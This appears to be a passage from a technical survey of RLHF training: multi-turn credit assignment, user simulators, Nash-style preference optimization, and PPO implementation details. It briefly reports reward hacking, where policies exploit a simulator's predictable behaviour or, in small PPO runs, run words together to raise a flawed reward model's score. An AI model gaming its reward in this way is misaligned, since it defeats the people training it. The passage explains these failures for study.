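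*VinePPO* (2024) replaces the critic's value estimate at an intermediate point in a sampled response with the average reward of several new continuations generated from that point. These continuations don't update the policy directly. On math problems with a verifiable reward, the estimates were unbiased, while PPO's critic made systematic errors.

Sampling continuations takes a lot of compute, since nine continuations from each of ten points add 90 generations per response. The estimates are still noisy. If the rewards of continuations have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two nine-sample averages has a standard error of 0.47, which is larger than the effect of most single steps. With a learned reward, the reward model must also score every continuation, and averaging reduces sampling noise but doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

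Some newer methods rely on information that only a checker has. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) runs a finished response through the policy twice, once with the information behind one reward and once without it. The tokens whose predictions change most get most of that reward's credit. If a database query selects the wrong column, the penalty falls mainly on the column name. A reward model trained on comparisons doesn't come with a similar statement of what it checks. *ARCA* (2026) describes another recent method, PSPO, which uses potential-based shaping to build token rewards from outcomes.

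### Why the best reply can be the wrong move

In a conversation, credit also has to pass between turns. Suppose a user asks for a packing list for Iceland without giving the season. The assistant can ask for the season or guess summer, which is right half the time. A judge who sees only the conversation so far scores a full list 0.7, a clarifying question 0.3, and a list that fits known dates 0.9. The last column gives the user's own rating at the end of the conversation.

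| What happens | First reply | Average over turns | Sum over turns | User's final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guess is right | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| The guess is wrong, and a second list corrects it | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| The assistant asks, then writes the list | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Asking leads to a final rating of 0.8, compared with an average of 0.6 for guessing. RLHF on single replies trains the assistant to guess, since the question scores lower than the list. Averaging the judge's scores over turns does not fix this, and summing them ranks the failed guess highest because it gives the assistant a second chance to score. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains an assistant to maximize average ratings over turns, using either an outside judge or the simulated user's own ratings. Training with the judge, which sees only the history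 so far, can have the same problem.

### Learning from whole conversations

Optimizing the final outcome of a conversation requires few changes to the policy gradient. The conversation's probability is the product of the probabilities the policy assigns to its own replies and the probabilities of the user's messages. Only the policy's probabilities depend on its parameters, so the loss excludes the user's messages, which remain as context. The difficulty is estimating how much each reply contributed to a result several turns later.

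The labels can also come from comparisons of entire conversations. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) frames training on such comparisons as a game between policies and uses a value function to pass the preference back to earlier turns. In its test environment, where a teacher model explains a topic to a simulated student, training on whole conversations beat RLHF on single turns.

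REFUEL, from *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), needs no critic. It generates two replies, $y$ and $y'$, to the same history $h$, continues both conversations to the end with the current policy, and records the later rewards $R$ and $R'$. It then minimizes

$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid h)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y'\mid h)}-(R-R')\right)^2.$$

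This is the ratio form of the closed-form optimum, with the previous policy as the reference. In the packing example, the expected outcome is 0.8 for asking and 0.6 for guessing, so at $\beta=0.5$ the target multiplies the odds of asking rather than guessing by $e^{0.4}\approx1.5$. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained this way outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in long simulated conversations.

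Two other methods learn a critic for turns. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) trains a critic on whole replies and can reuse old conversations to do so. A policy gradient then spreads each reply's advantage over its tokens. On tasks with a defined success reward, such as guessing games, ArCHer needed about a hundredth as many samples as earlier methods. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the critic information that the policy lacks, such as the reference solution. For example, a critic given the January travel date could give the summer list a low score immediately. On programming and web design tasks with a simulated collaborator, SWEET-RL improved success and win rates by six percentage points over other multi-turn methods.

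The usual arrangement in 2026 combines GRPO with a frozen simulated user. *MIMESIS* (2026) samples a group of complete conversations for each task and standardizes their task rewards. The simulator also produces private thoughts and reactions, which the method turns into coaching notes on individual replies. The agent learns from these notes during training but does not receive them when it generates a conversation. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) also uses the simulated user's immediate reaction to help assign credit to a turn, on airline and retail service tasks. Immediate reactions are informative when a reply is plainly wrong, but, like single-turn scores, they can undervalue a question that users dislike but that later saves them time.

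### How realistic the simulated user is

Nearly all of these results come from experiments with simulated users. A simulator is part of the reward because it determines how the conversation continues, so a policy can learn to exploit the simulator's predictable behavior just as it exploits a reward model's errors.

In the packing example, suppose the simulator always answers questions, but 30% of real users give up when the assistant asks one, and those conversations get a final rating of zero. The value of asking falls from 0.8 with the simulator to $0.7\times0.8=0.56$ with real users, below the 0.6 for guessing. Training with the simulator would then teach the assistant to ask when guessing is better, even with a perfect measure of the final outcome.

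Reinforcement learning can improve or worsen user simulators. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) starts from a simulator fine-tuned on real conversations and rewards it both for pursuing its task and for sounding natural. Rewarding only task pursuit can lead the simulated user to put every detail into its first message, which would give an assistant trained with it no reason to ask questions.

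*MUSE* (2026) scores each simulated message with a learned reward model and averages the scores over the conversation, so its simulator can inherit the reward model's errors. *TRACER* (2026) compares simulated conversations with real ones. It aligns the two so that a simulated user who reaches the same point a turn later isn't counted as wrong throughout. *TRACER* trains its simulator against one fixed assistant. Once training changes the assistant's behavior, the simulator has to respond to messages unlike those it learned from, which is the same problem that leads teams to refresh reward models.

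*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test with people. It scores a candidate reply by simulating the next few turns and judging the resulting conversations on task success, efficiency and interactivity. In a study with 201 participants, the trained assistant raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time users spent by 10.4%, so skills learned with a simulator can carry over to people. The study does not isolate how much the simulator's realism contributed. Its participants had also agreed to finish a task, so they were probably more patient with questions than ordinary users.

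A team can check its simulator before training by comparing it with logged conversations. The most useful quantities to compare are how often users answer a question, how much they reveal in their first message, and how often they leave. After training, testing the policy on a second simulator built from a different model can expose behaviors that work only on the first. If the simulated users in both are too patient, only a trial with real users will reveal it.

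## Optimizing pairwise preferences without a scalar reward

The methods described so far give each response a score, and scores rank responses in a single order. Zeng and colleagues point out that using a reward function means assuming preferences are transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Several algorithms drop this assumption and train the policy directly on comparisons.

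### When one score per response fails

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If the training data contain each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry loss gives all three the same score. Every policy then earns the same average reward, even though a policy that always answers A loses 70% of its comparisons with one that always answers C. A policy that chooses A, B and C with equal probability wins half its comparisons with any other policy.

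A KL penalty doesn't fix this. When all answers have equal scores, the optimal policy is the reference policy, however lopsided it is. If the reference policy answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, a policy that always answers C beats it in 64% of comparisons.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that when preferences don't fit a Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting scores also depend on the distribution of responses in the training data. If both responses in each pair come from the lopsided policy above, C gets the highest score because it is usually compared with A, which it beats. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy to C. Retraining the reward model on new comparisons normally corrects its errors, but here the new comparisons favor B and the next round favors A again, so the policy keeps cycling.

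Majority preferences can form a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three people rank three responses as A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

### The preference game

A preference model takes a prompt and two responses and returns $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. Munos and colleagues built one by prompting a language model to name the better of two summaries and fine-tuning it on about 93,000 human comparisons. Its test accuracy peaked at about 78%, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size.

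The algorithms treat training as a game in which each of two players chooses a policy and is paid its win rate against the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces this formulation to Wang and colleagues in 2023. The solution is the Nash policy, the one with the best worst-case win rate:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

The game is symmetric, so the Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy. In the three-response example, the Nash policy is the uniform mixture. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call it the minimax winner, a term from social choice theory. They note that if some reward function does explain the preferences, the Nash policy maximizes that reward. Even then, if the policy is restricted, maximizing average reward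 and maximizing the win rate can lead to different policies, because only average reward depends on the size of each win.

The guarantee covers only the average over prompts, as judged by a preference model that may be wrong, and a policy can win half its comparisons with poor answers if the alternatives are no better. Both papers also present the Nash policy as fairer to people with different tastes, which is true when majorities tie or form a cycle. But if 51% of people prefer A to every other response, the Nash policy always answers A, even if the other 49% dislike it.

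Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for both players:

$$P_\beta(\pi\succ\pi')=P(\pi\succ\pi')-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This game has exactly one Nash policy, and it satisfies

$$\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi^*_\beta\mid x)/\beta}.$$

That is the closed-form optimum from RLHF, except that a response's win rate against the policy replaces its reward. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, the unbounded scores that cause catastrophic Goodhart cannot occur.

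### Self-play and its circling

Solving a two-player game would normally mean training two language models. Swamy and colleagues proved that one is enough. Two identical copies would face the same losses and make identical updates, so a single policy can play against itself. For a language model, their self-play preference optimization (SPO) works as follows:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
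2. Compare every pair with a preference model or another judge.
3. Give each response a reward equal to its share of wins.
4. Update the policy with an ordinary policy-gradient method such as PPO.

Only the source of the reward differs from the usual loop, but eight responses need 28 comparisons instead of eight scores.

In the idealized version, each update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta\,w_t(x,y)},$$

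where $w_t$ is the response's win rate against the current policy and $\eta$ is the step size. At the lopsided policy from the example, A, B and C have win rates of 50%, 36% and 64%, so the update favors C. As C becomes common, B starts to win more. The policy can circle the Nash policy in this way without settling on it.

SPO's guarantee therefore covers the average of all the policies. Over $T$ rounds, the average's distance from optimal play typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, or roughly as $1/T$ if one policy is clearly best. Using that average would require storing every checkpoint and picking one at random for each answer. The practical version returns the checkpoint that does best on validation data, but the guarantee does not apply to that checkpoint.

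Swamy and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with a cyclic preference in which each direction of travel loses to the directions just ahead of it. During training, the robot's final positions traced full circles. The positions were right on average, although a policy that heads in one direction can always be beaten. On cyclic preferences over three discrete options, SPO found the Nash policy almost exactly, while a policy trained on a continually updated reward model usually settled on one option.

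These experiments did not include language models. Both methods used the same policy optimizer and could query preferences throughout training, so the comparison isolated the effect of the reward source. When a true reward determined the preferences, SPO matched or beat the reward model. When some labels were randomly flipped, the reward model did noticeably better on some tasks, probably because fitting it averages out the errors.

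### Nash-MD and convergence of the last policy

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD (MD stands for mirror descent) so that the final policy converges, not just the average. The opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1-m}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{m}.$$

Each step of the language-model version has four parts:

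1. Sample a response $y$ from the current policy.
2. Sample an opposing response $y'$ from the mixture, averaging the two models' logits at every token with weights $1-m$ and $m$.
3. Compute $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$ with the preference model.
4. Update the policy on $y$ alone, with advantage $P(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$.

The baseline of one half is the policy's win rate against itself, so the method needs no critic.

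The theory sets $m=\eta\beta$ and assumes exact updates. The distance to the Nash policy of the penalized game then satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{t+1})\le(1-\eta\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\,\|\,\pi_t)+2\eta^2.$$

The KL penalty supplies the factor $1-\eta\beta$, which removes a fraction of the remaining distance at every step. If the step size shrinks suitably, the distance after $T$ rounds is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. A larger $\beta$ speeds up convergence but moves the target closer to the reference policy. At $\beta=0.008$, the value in the team's summarization experiments, the bound after 10,000 steps is about 12.5 nats, which is too loose to guarantee much about those runs.

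The experiments started from a T5X-Large SFT model trained on Reddit summaries. PaLM 2 Large judged 2,000 samples for each pair of policies, which gives a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

| Policy | Win rate against SFT | Against RLHF | Against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a reward model | 99.0% | – | 51.1% |
| Self-play ($m=0$) | 98.3% | 48.9% | – |
| Nash-MD, $m=0.125$ | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
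| Nash-MD, $m=0.375$ | 98.7% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Nash-MD, $m=0.75$ | 96.5% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| Trained to beat the SFT model ($m=1$) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% |

The policy trained only to beat the SFT model was the worst of the six even at that task. Munos and colleagues suspect it overfitted the preference model. Nash-MD with a small $m$ beat self-play with the same preference model and $\beta$, so the choice of opponent probably mattered, although the team did not tune each method separately. The comparison with RLHF is weaker evidence because the RLHF run used a slightly less accurate model and a $\beta$ of 0.05. Munos and colleagues do not claim their approach is superior.

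Later methods aim for faster convergence. In 2025 Yuheng Zhang and colleagues applied optimistic mirror descent, which counts the latest win rates twice and subtracts the previous ones to anticipate the opponent's next move and reduce cycling. Their bound on how far a policy can be exploited falls as $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$. In the same year Mingzhi Wang and colleagues introduced magnetic preference optimization (MPO), which periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. Its last policy converges to the Nash policy of the unpenalized game.

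### Regression and contrastive forms

SPO and Nash-MD use policy gradients to optimize a reward that changes whenever the policy changes. Three other methods instead use supervised learning in each round to fit a target similar to the idealized SPO update.

Despite its similar name, SPPO, from Yue Wu and colleagues, is a separate method from SPO. It samples several responses per prompt, estimates each one's win rate from pairwise comparisons, and minimizes

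$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\big(w_t(x,y)-\tfrac12\big)\Big)^2.$$

The one half approximates the normalizing constant. A response that wins more than half its comparisons becomes more likely, and one that wins fewer becomes less likely.

*Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO; Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) fits the difference between two responses' log ratios, which cancels the normalizing constant. The target is the probability $\sigma(w_t(x,y_1)-w_t(x,y_2))$. The policy's prediction divides the difference in log ratios by $\eta$ and applies $\sigma$, and it is trained to match the target with a cross-entropy loss.

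INPO, also from Yuheng Zhang and colleagues, avoids estimating win rates. It samples two responses from the current policy, obtains one verdict, and minimizes

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big)^2,$$

where $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ is the same mixture as in Nash-MD, with $m=\eta\beta$. A single verdict is a noisy substitute for the gap in win rates, but because both responses come from $\pi_t$, the noise averages out of the gradient.

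Rosset and colleagues also show that an exact DNO update always produces a policy that beats the previous one. This does not guarantee steady progress when preferences are cyclic. Training could move from policy A to C, then to B, then back to A, with each policy beating its predecessor 70% of the time.

The practical version of DNO simplifies the procedure:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy, and add one from a stronger teacher model.
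2. Have a language model rate all of them.
3. Keep the pairs with a large gap in ratings.
4. Train on those pairs with the DPO loss, using the current policy as the reference.
5. Repeat, and keep the policy that does best on validation data.

Win rates differ by at most 1, so the exact target never exceeds $\sigma(1)\approx73\%$, whereas the DPO loss pushes the prediction toward 100%. Rosset and colleagues justify replacing the exact target with the DPO loss by scaling up the rewards and keeping only large-margin pairs. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge and teacher, their 7-billion-parameter model rose from 7% to 33% in length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0.

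In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented this procedure with GPT-4o as judge and teacher. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7% | 2,237 |
| SFT, 3 epochs | 33.7% | 2,417 |
| Offline DPO, 3 epochs | 37.0% | 2,173 |
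| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 3,281 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 3,786 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 41.4% | 1,873 |

A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 6.8% to 18.4%, while its answers became more than five times as long.

### Whether the game produces the gains

DNO's gains almost certainly do not come from handling cyclic preferences. In Tsai and colleagues' version, GPT-4o scores every candidate from 0 to 6. These scores put the candidates in a single order, so the training pairs for a prompt cannot form a cycle.

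The ablations suggest that the teacher matters more than the number of policy samples. Removing the teacher's responses, removing pairs from earlier rounds, or accepting only pairs in which the teacher wins lowered the result by 6 to 10 points. Varying the number of policy samples per prompt from one to seven changed it by at most 2.1 points. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge instead of GPT-4o, the 8-billion-parameter model kept 62% of its gain.

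Even these results need caution because each configuration had only one training run, and GPT-4o was the teacher, the training judge, the evaluation judge and the opponent. Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that language-model judges favor models trained on the judges' own output. Plain fine-tuning on the GPT-4o responses could account for part of the gain, but they did not test it. Fresh samples may also have helped, but the comparison with offline DPO can't isolate their effect because that baseline learned from older models' responses.

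Results from other methods are inconclusive. INPO reached 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with an open-weight preference model and no proprietary teacher, so a stronger proprietary model is not essential. But SimPO, an offline method that doesn't frame training as a game, reached 44.7% from a different Llama 3 starting point. In Tsai and colleagues' runs, SPPO finished slightly below the starting model, though they tuned only its learning rate and draw no conclusion from the result. A cleaner test would use the same samples and judge throughout and vary only whether the reward is a fitted score or a win rate.

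### How common cycles are

The case for these methods depends on how often real preferences are cyclic, and direct evidence is scarce. Swamy and colleagues cite classic psychology experiments on individuals and groups. Tsai and colleagues cite a theoretical result that cycles are very likely under one model of random preferences. Neither group counts cycles in the comparisons that developers use to train language models.

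Common datasets would not reveal preference cycles, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A single comparison per prompt cannot form a cycle, and neither can one labeler's ranking, such as those collected for InstructGPT. UltraFeedback contains a separate rating for each response, which also produces a single order.

In the full results from Munos and colleagues, PaLM 2 compared 14 models with one another, and a single ranking is consistent with every result except for a few near-ties within the margin of error. This suggests that cycles between whole policies are rare with that judge. It doesn't rule out cycles between responses to individual prompts, or among people who want different things.

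A team can check its data for cyclic preferences by collecting all three comparisons among three responses, with many labelers for each pair. One label per pair would be misleading. If people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 70% of the time, 21% of such triples will look cyclic by chance. A genuine cycle of the same strength will look cyclic 37% of the time. Thirty labels per pair give a standard error of about nine percentage points, enough to distinguish a 70% majority from a tie. If genuine cycles are rare, a scalar reward takes less compute and loses little.

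## Implementation details and hyperparameters

Most mistakes in an RLHF program don't stop it from running, and Lambert warns in *Lecture 4* of his RLHF course that the hardest bugs are these silent ones, such as wrong masks and stale stored values, rather than errors in the mathematics. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) is the fullest open list of implementation details for training with a learned reward. In it, Huang and colleagues at Hugging Face and other institutions rebuilt Stiennon and colleagues' summarization pipeline with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained every model with four random seeds, used one learning rate throughout, and published the failed runs too. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

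### Checks before the first update

Before the first gradient step, every importance ratio should be 1 and the KL from the reference policy should be zero, apart from small numerical differences. This is worth checking on one batch.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, makes the check fail because two passes over the same text give different log-probabilities. The ratios then scatter around 1, and the KL estimate is unreliable. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off in all three training stages.

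A mismatched sampling temperature is harder to notice. The sampler divides the logits by the temperature, and the code that recomputes log-probabilities must do the same. If the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a sampler at a temperature of 0.7 draws them with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the training code omits the temperature, the ratios of its probabilities to the sampler's start at 0.91 and 1.65, and the second is outside PPO's usual clip range. If the code omits the temperature from both the old and the new log-probabilities, the ratios start at 1 and the check passes, even though the update uses a different distribution from the one that was sampled. Comparing the recomputed log-probabilities with the sampler's own reveals the error. In an informal test in 2023, Hugging Face found that leaving out the scaling made the KL rise faster than expected and performance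 deteriorate.

Responses differ in length, so code adds padding tokens to the shorter ones in a batch. Huang and colleagues padded prompts on the left for generation, because new text continues from the right-hand end, but padded on the right when training the reward model. Comparing the reward model's scores for the same text under both schemes can reveal errors. The scores should be nearly equal, and with their largest reward model they differed by 0.0005 points on average. A much larger difference suggests that the model is attending to padding or that the position numbers are wrong.

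Lambert lists several masking and storage bugs that let a run continue while it learns the wrong thing. Each has a simple test.

| Mistake | Effect | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The policy loss includes prompt tokens | Gradient goes to text the policy did not write | The loss covers more tokens than the policy generated |
| The loss includes padding | The policy and critic train on filler | Adding padding to a batch changes its loss |
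| The score goes to the last column instead of the last generated token | Short responses lose their score | A short response's rewards add up to its KL charge alone |
| Stored log-probabilities stand in for current ones | Clipping never takes effect | Ratios are still 1 on the second pass over a batch |

### Ending a response

The padding token and the end-of-sequence token should be different. Many scripts use one token for both because some models have no padding token. Code that excludes padding from the loss then excludes the end token too, so the SFT model never learns to stop and its summaries run to the length limit. Decoding one training example along with its mask shows whether the end token counts toward the loss.

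The reward model also depends on the end token, because its training loss applied only there. Huang and colleagues show a 1-billion-parameter reward model's outputs across one summary. The outputs begin at −4.87, reach 0.24 on the final question mark, and end at 0.65 on the end token. Outputs at earlier tokens are almost always negative and aren't valid scores. Reading this summary's score one token early would give 0.24 instead of 0.65, an error small enough to go unnoticed.

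A response that hits the length limit has no end token and therefore no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave such responses a fixed score of −1, which also encouraged the policy to finish within the 53-token limit. Ziegler and colleagues used the same value in 2019 for continuations without a period in the right place. But −1 is a penalty only if finished responses normally score higher. In two printed examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave ordinary SFT summaries −3.4 and −4.0. If most responses scored that low, the policy would get a higher reward by never finishing. A team can avoid this by checking the SFT model's scores first and setting the fixed value well below most of them.

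Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) subtract a penalty from an unfinished response's score instead of replacing the score in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*. Subtracting the penalty lowers the score regardless of where the reward model's zero point is, but the size of the penalty must still suit the spread of the scores, and the original score is still unreliable.

A third option, used in reasoning work with verifiable rewards, is overlong filtering, which drops unfinished responses from the loss. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) adopts it for agent tasks, arguing that badly designed rewards for overlong responses add noise. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports no benefit from it. The share of overlong responses rose, possibly because many were repetitive and only a negative reward would discourage them. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) found that filtering helped with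 a limit of 8,000 tokens but did little at 20,000.

Disagreement over whether to penalize responses cut off at the length limit is mostly about long reasoning that is good but unfinished. A summary or chat answer that reaches a sensible length limit has usually gone wrong, so penalizing truncation is the better default in RLHF.

### Starting the critic and the optimizer

Huang and colleagues initialized the critic from the reward model. As the outputs above show, such a critic at first predicts about −5 after the first token and close to zero at the end. Yuan and colleagues blamed this rising pattern for PPO's collapse on long reasoning. Training still succeeded for Huang and colleagues because the summaries were short, but longer responses call for the value pretraining that Yuan and colleagues used.

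The optimizer has a less obvious setting. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient plus a small constant, $\varepsilon$, which keeps steps small when gradients are tiny. PyTorch's version behaves like the older TensorFlow one with a constant of

$$\hat\varepsilon_t=\varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t},$$

where $t$ is the step number and $\beta_2$ is an Adam setting, usually 0.999. On the first step this is only 3% of $\varepsilon$. For a parameter with a gradient of $10^{-5}$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, PyTorch's first step is half the learning rate, and TensorFlow's is about 3% of it.

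When Hugging Face ported OpenAI's 2019 code, PyTorch's Adam caused clipping 4.4 times as often early in training as TensorFlow's Adam, and the policy change, measured by KL, was six times as large. The smallest GPT-2 performed about as well in the end with either optimizer, but with GPT-2 XL the KL spiked under PyTorch's Adam, reaching 17.5 in one seed. Huang and colleagues later used PyTorch's AdamW with $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, a thousand times the library's default. Frequent clipping in the first few updates is a reason to check $\varepsilon$ before lowering the learning rate.

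### Normalizing scores, rewards and advantages

"Normalization" refers to several operations that happen at different points in the training loop and have different side effects. As an example, suppose four responses have raw scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8.

Centering subtracts the reward model's average score on the human-written reference responses from every score. If that average is 4, scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 become −2, 0, 2 and 4. The gaps between scores don't change, so the optimal policy doesn't either. However, the fixed score of −1 for unfinished responses is below all four scores before centering and above the lowest one afterwards. Huang and colleagues centered their scores by adjusting the bias of the reward model's output layer. Scoring the references again inside the PPO code should give an average near zero, and any other result points to an error in padding or in where the code reads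 the score. A newer option is to add a small loss that keeps scores near zero while the reward model trains. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) gives this loss a weight of 0.01.

Scaling the scores changes their spread and therefore the effective $\beta$. The 2019 code sampled responses from the original language model and adjusted the scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the four raw scores were that sample, they would become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Dividing by their standard deviation, 2.24, has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by 2.24. Without scaling, the same $\beta$ can be stronger with one reward model than with another. In Huang and colleagues' study, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.36 with the 2.8-billion-parameter reward model and 1.91 with the largest one, so the same $\beta$ was about 40% stronger relative to the spread with the 2.8-billion-parameter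 model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which follows the same recipe, normalizes with a running mean and standard deviation, so the effective $\beta$ can drift during a run.

Reward clipping limits the harm from a single extreme score. With bounds of ±1, the scaled scores become −1, −0.45, 0.45 and 1. If the policy improves until most responses score above the upper bound, those responses all receive the same reward, and the reward curve flattens at that bound.

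Reward whitening is an optional step that Huang and colleagues tested separately. It subtracts the mean from the per-token rewards that PPO uses, divides by their standard deviation and then adds the mean back. Suppose a response has five tokens and, ignoring KL, rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.8, so the rewards become −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 2.4. Whitening makes zero rewards negative whenever the mean reward is positive and the standard deviation is below 1.

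That may explain why whitening rewards made the summaries shorter and less often preferred by the judge in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Among summaries of similar length, models trained with and without whitening did about equally well. Huang and colleagues don't give a cause, and the sign of the effect depends on the batch, but there is little reason to turn whitening on.

Advantage whitening is more common. It subtracts the batch mean from the advantages and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the size of updates steady. For example, advantages of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 become −0.97, −0.65, 0 and 1.62. The update then makes the first two tokens less likely, even though all four did better than the critic predicted. Like GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, whitening also magnifies noise when all the advantages in a batch are tiny.

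These averages must exclude padding. If four padding positions with zero advantage are included, the same tokens get whitened advantages of −0.34, 0, 0.68 and 2.37, and the results depend on how much padding is in the batch. This error shows up as a nonzero mean of the whitened advantages over the real tokens.

### Default settings, then and now

The table compares Huang and colleagues' PPO defaults with two other recipes. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) used PPO on the HH dialogue data with an 8-billion-parameter learned reward model. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for safety classification, with Gemma-3-27B-IT as a judge. A dash means the setting does not apply or is not in the published list.

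| Setting | PPO, summaries (2024) | PPO, dialogue (2026) | GRPO, safety (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | $3\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Critic learning rate | $3\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | – |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Responses per batch | 512 | 256 | 2,048 (128 prompts × 16) |
| GAE $\lambda$ | 0.95 | 1.0 | – |
| Clip range | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |
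| Passes per batch | 4 | – | – |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | – | 1.2 |
| Longest response (tokens) | 53 | 256 | 512 |
| Length of run | 1,000,000 responses | About 420 updates | 10 epochs |

The newer PPO run used a $\beta$ fifty times smaller, but it was also much shorter (about 107,000 responses, if each update used one batch), and its reward model's scores may have a different spread. The settings in all three lists worked in the runs that used them, but none of the lists shows that they are optimal.

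Even the 2024 defaults did not work every time. The quality of the reward model mattered a great deal:

| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out human comparisons | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.628 | About 0.4 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.669 | 0.726 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.689 | 0.767 |

The smallest model's accuracy varied widely across batches of labels, from 0.508 (about chance) on one to 0.771 on another. Its agreement with GPT-3.5 was worse than chance. DPO, trained on the same comparisons in the same order, ranked held-out pairs less accurately than the ordinary reward model at all three sizes.

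In two of the 1-billion-parameter PPO runs, the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred the policies' summaries to the reference summaries less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to run words together into long strings without spaces. At $\beta=0.05$, the KL penalty subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points from the reward, but both runs still ended with higher penalized reward than the others. PPO was successfully maximizing its objective, so a better optimizer would not have helped.

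### What to tune first

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts five to seven core hyperparameters for supervised fine-tuning and often more than 12 interacting ones for PPO. Searching every combination is infeasible, so the order in which they are tuned matters.

Each of them first requires a usable comparison. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about small-budget runs with verifiable rewards, describes a ranking based on 36 test samples that changed when the evaluation grew to 500. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about eight percentage points with 36 samples and two with 500. Seeds also matter, since the failed runs above used the same hyperparameters as the successful ones.

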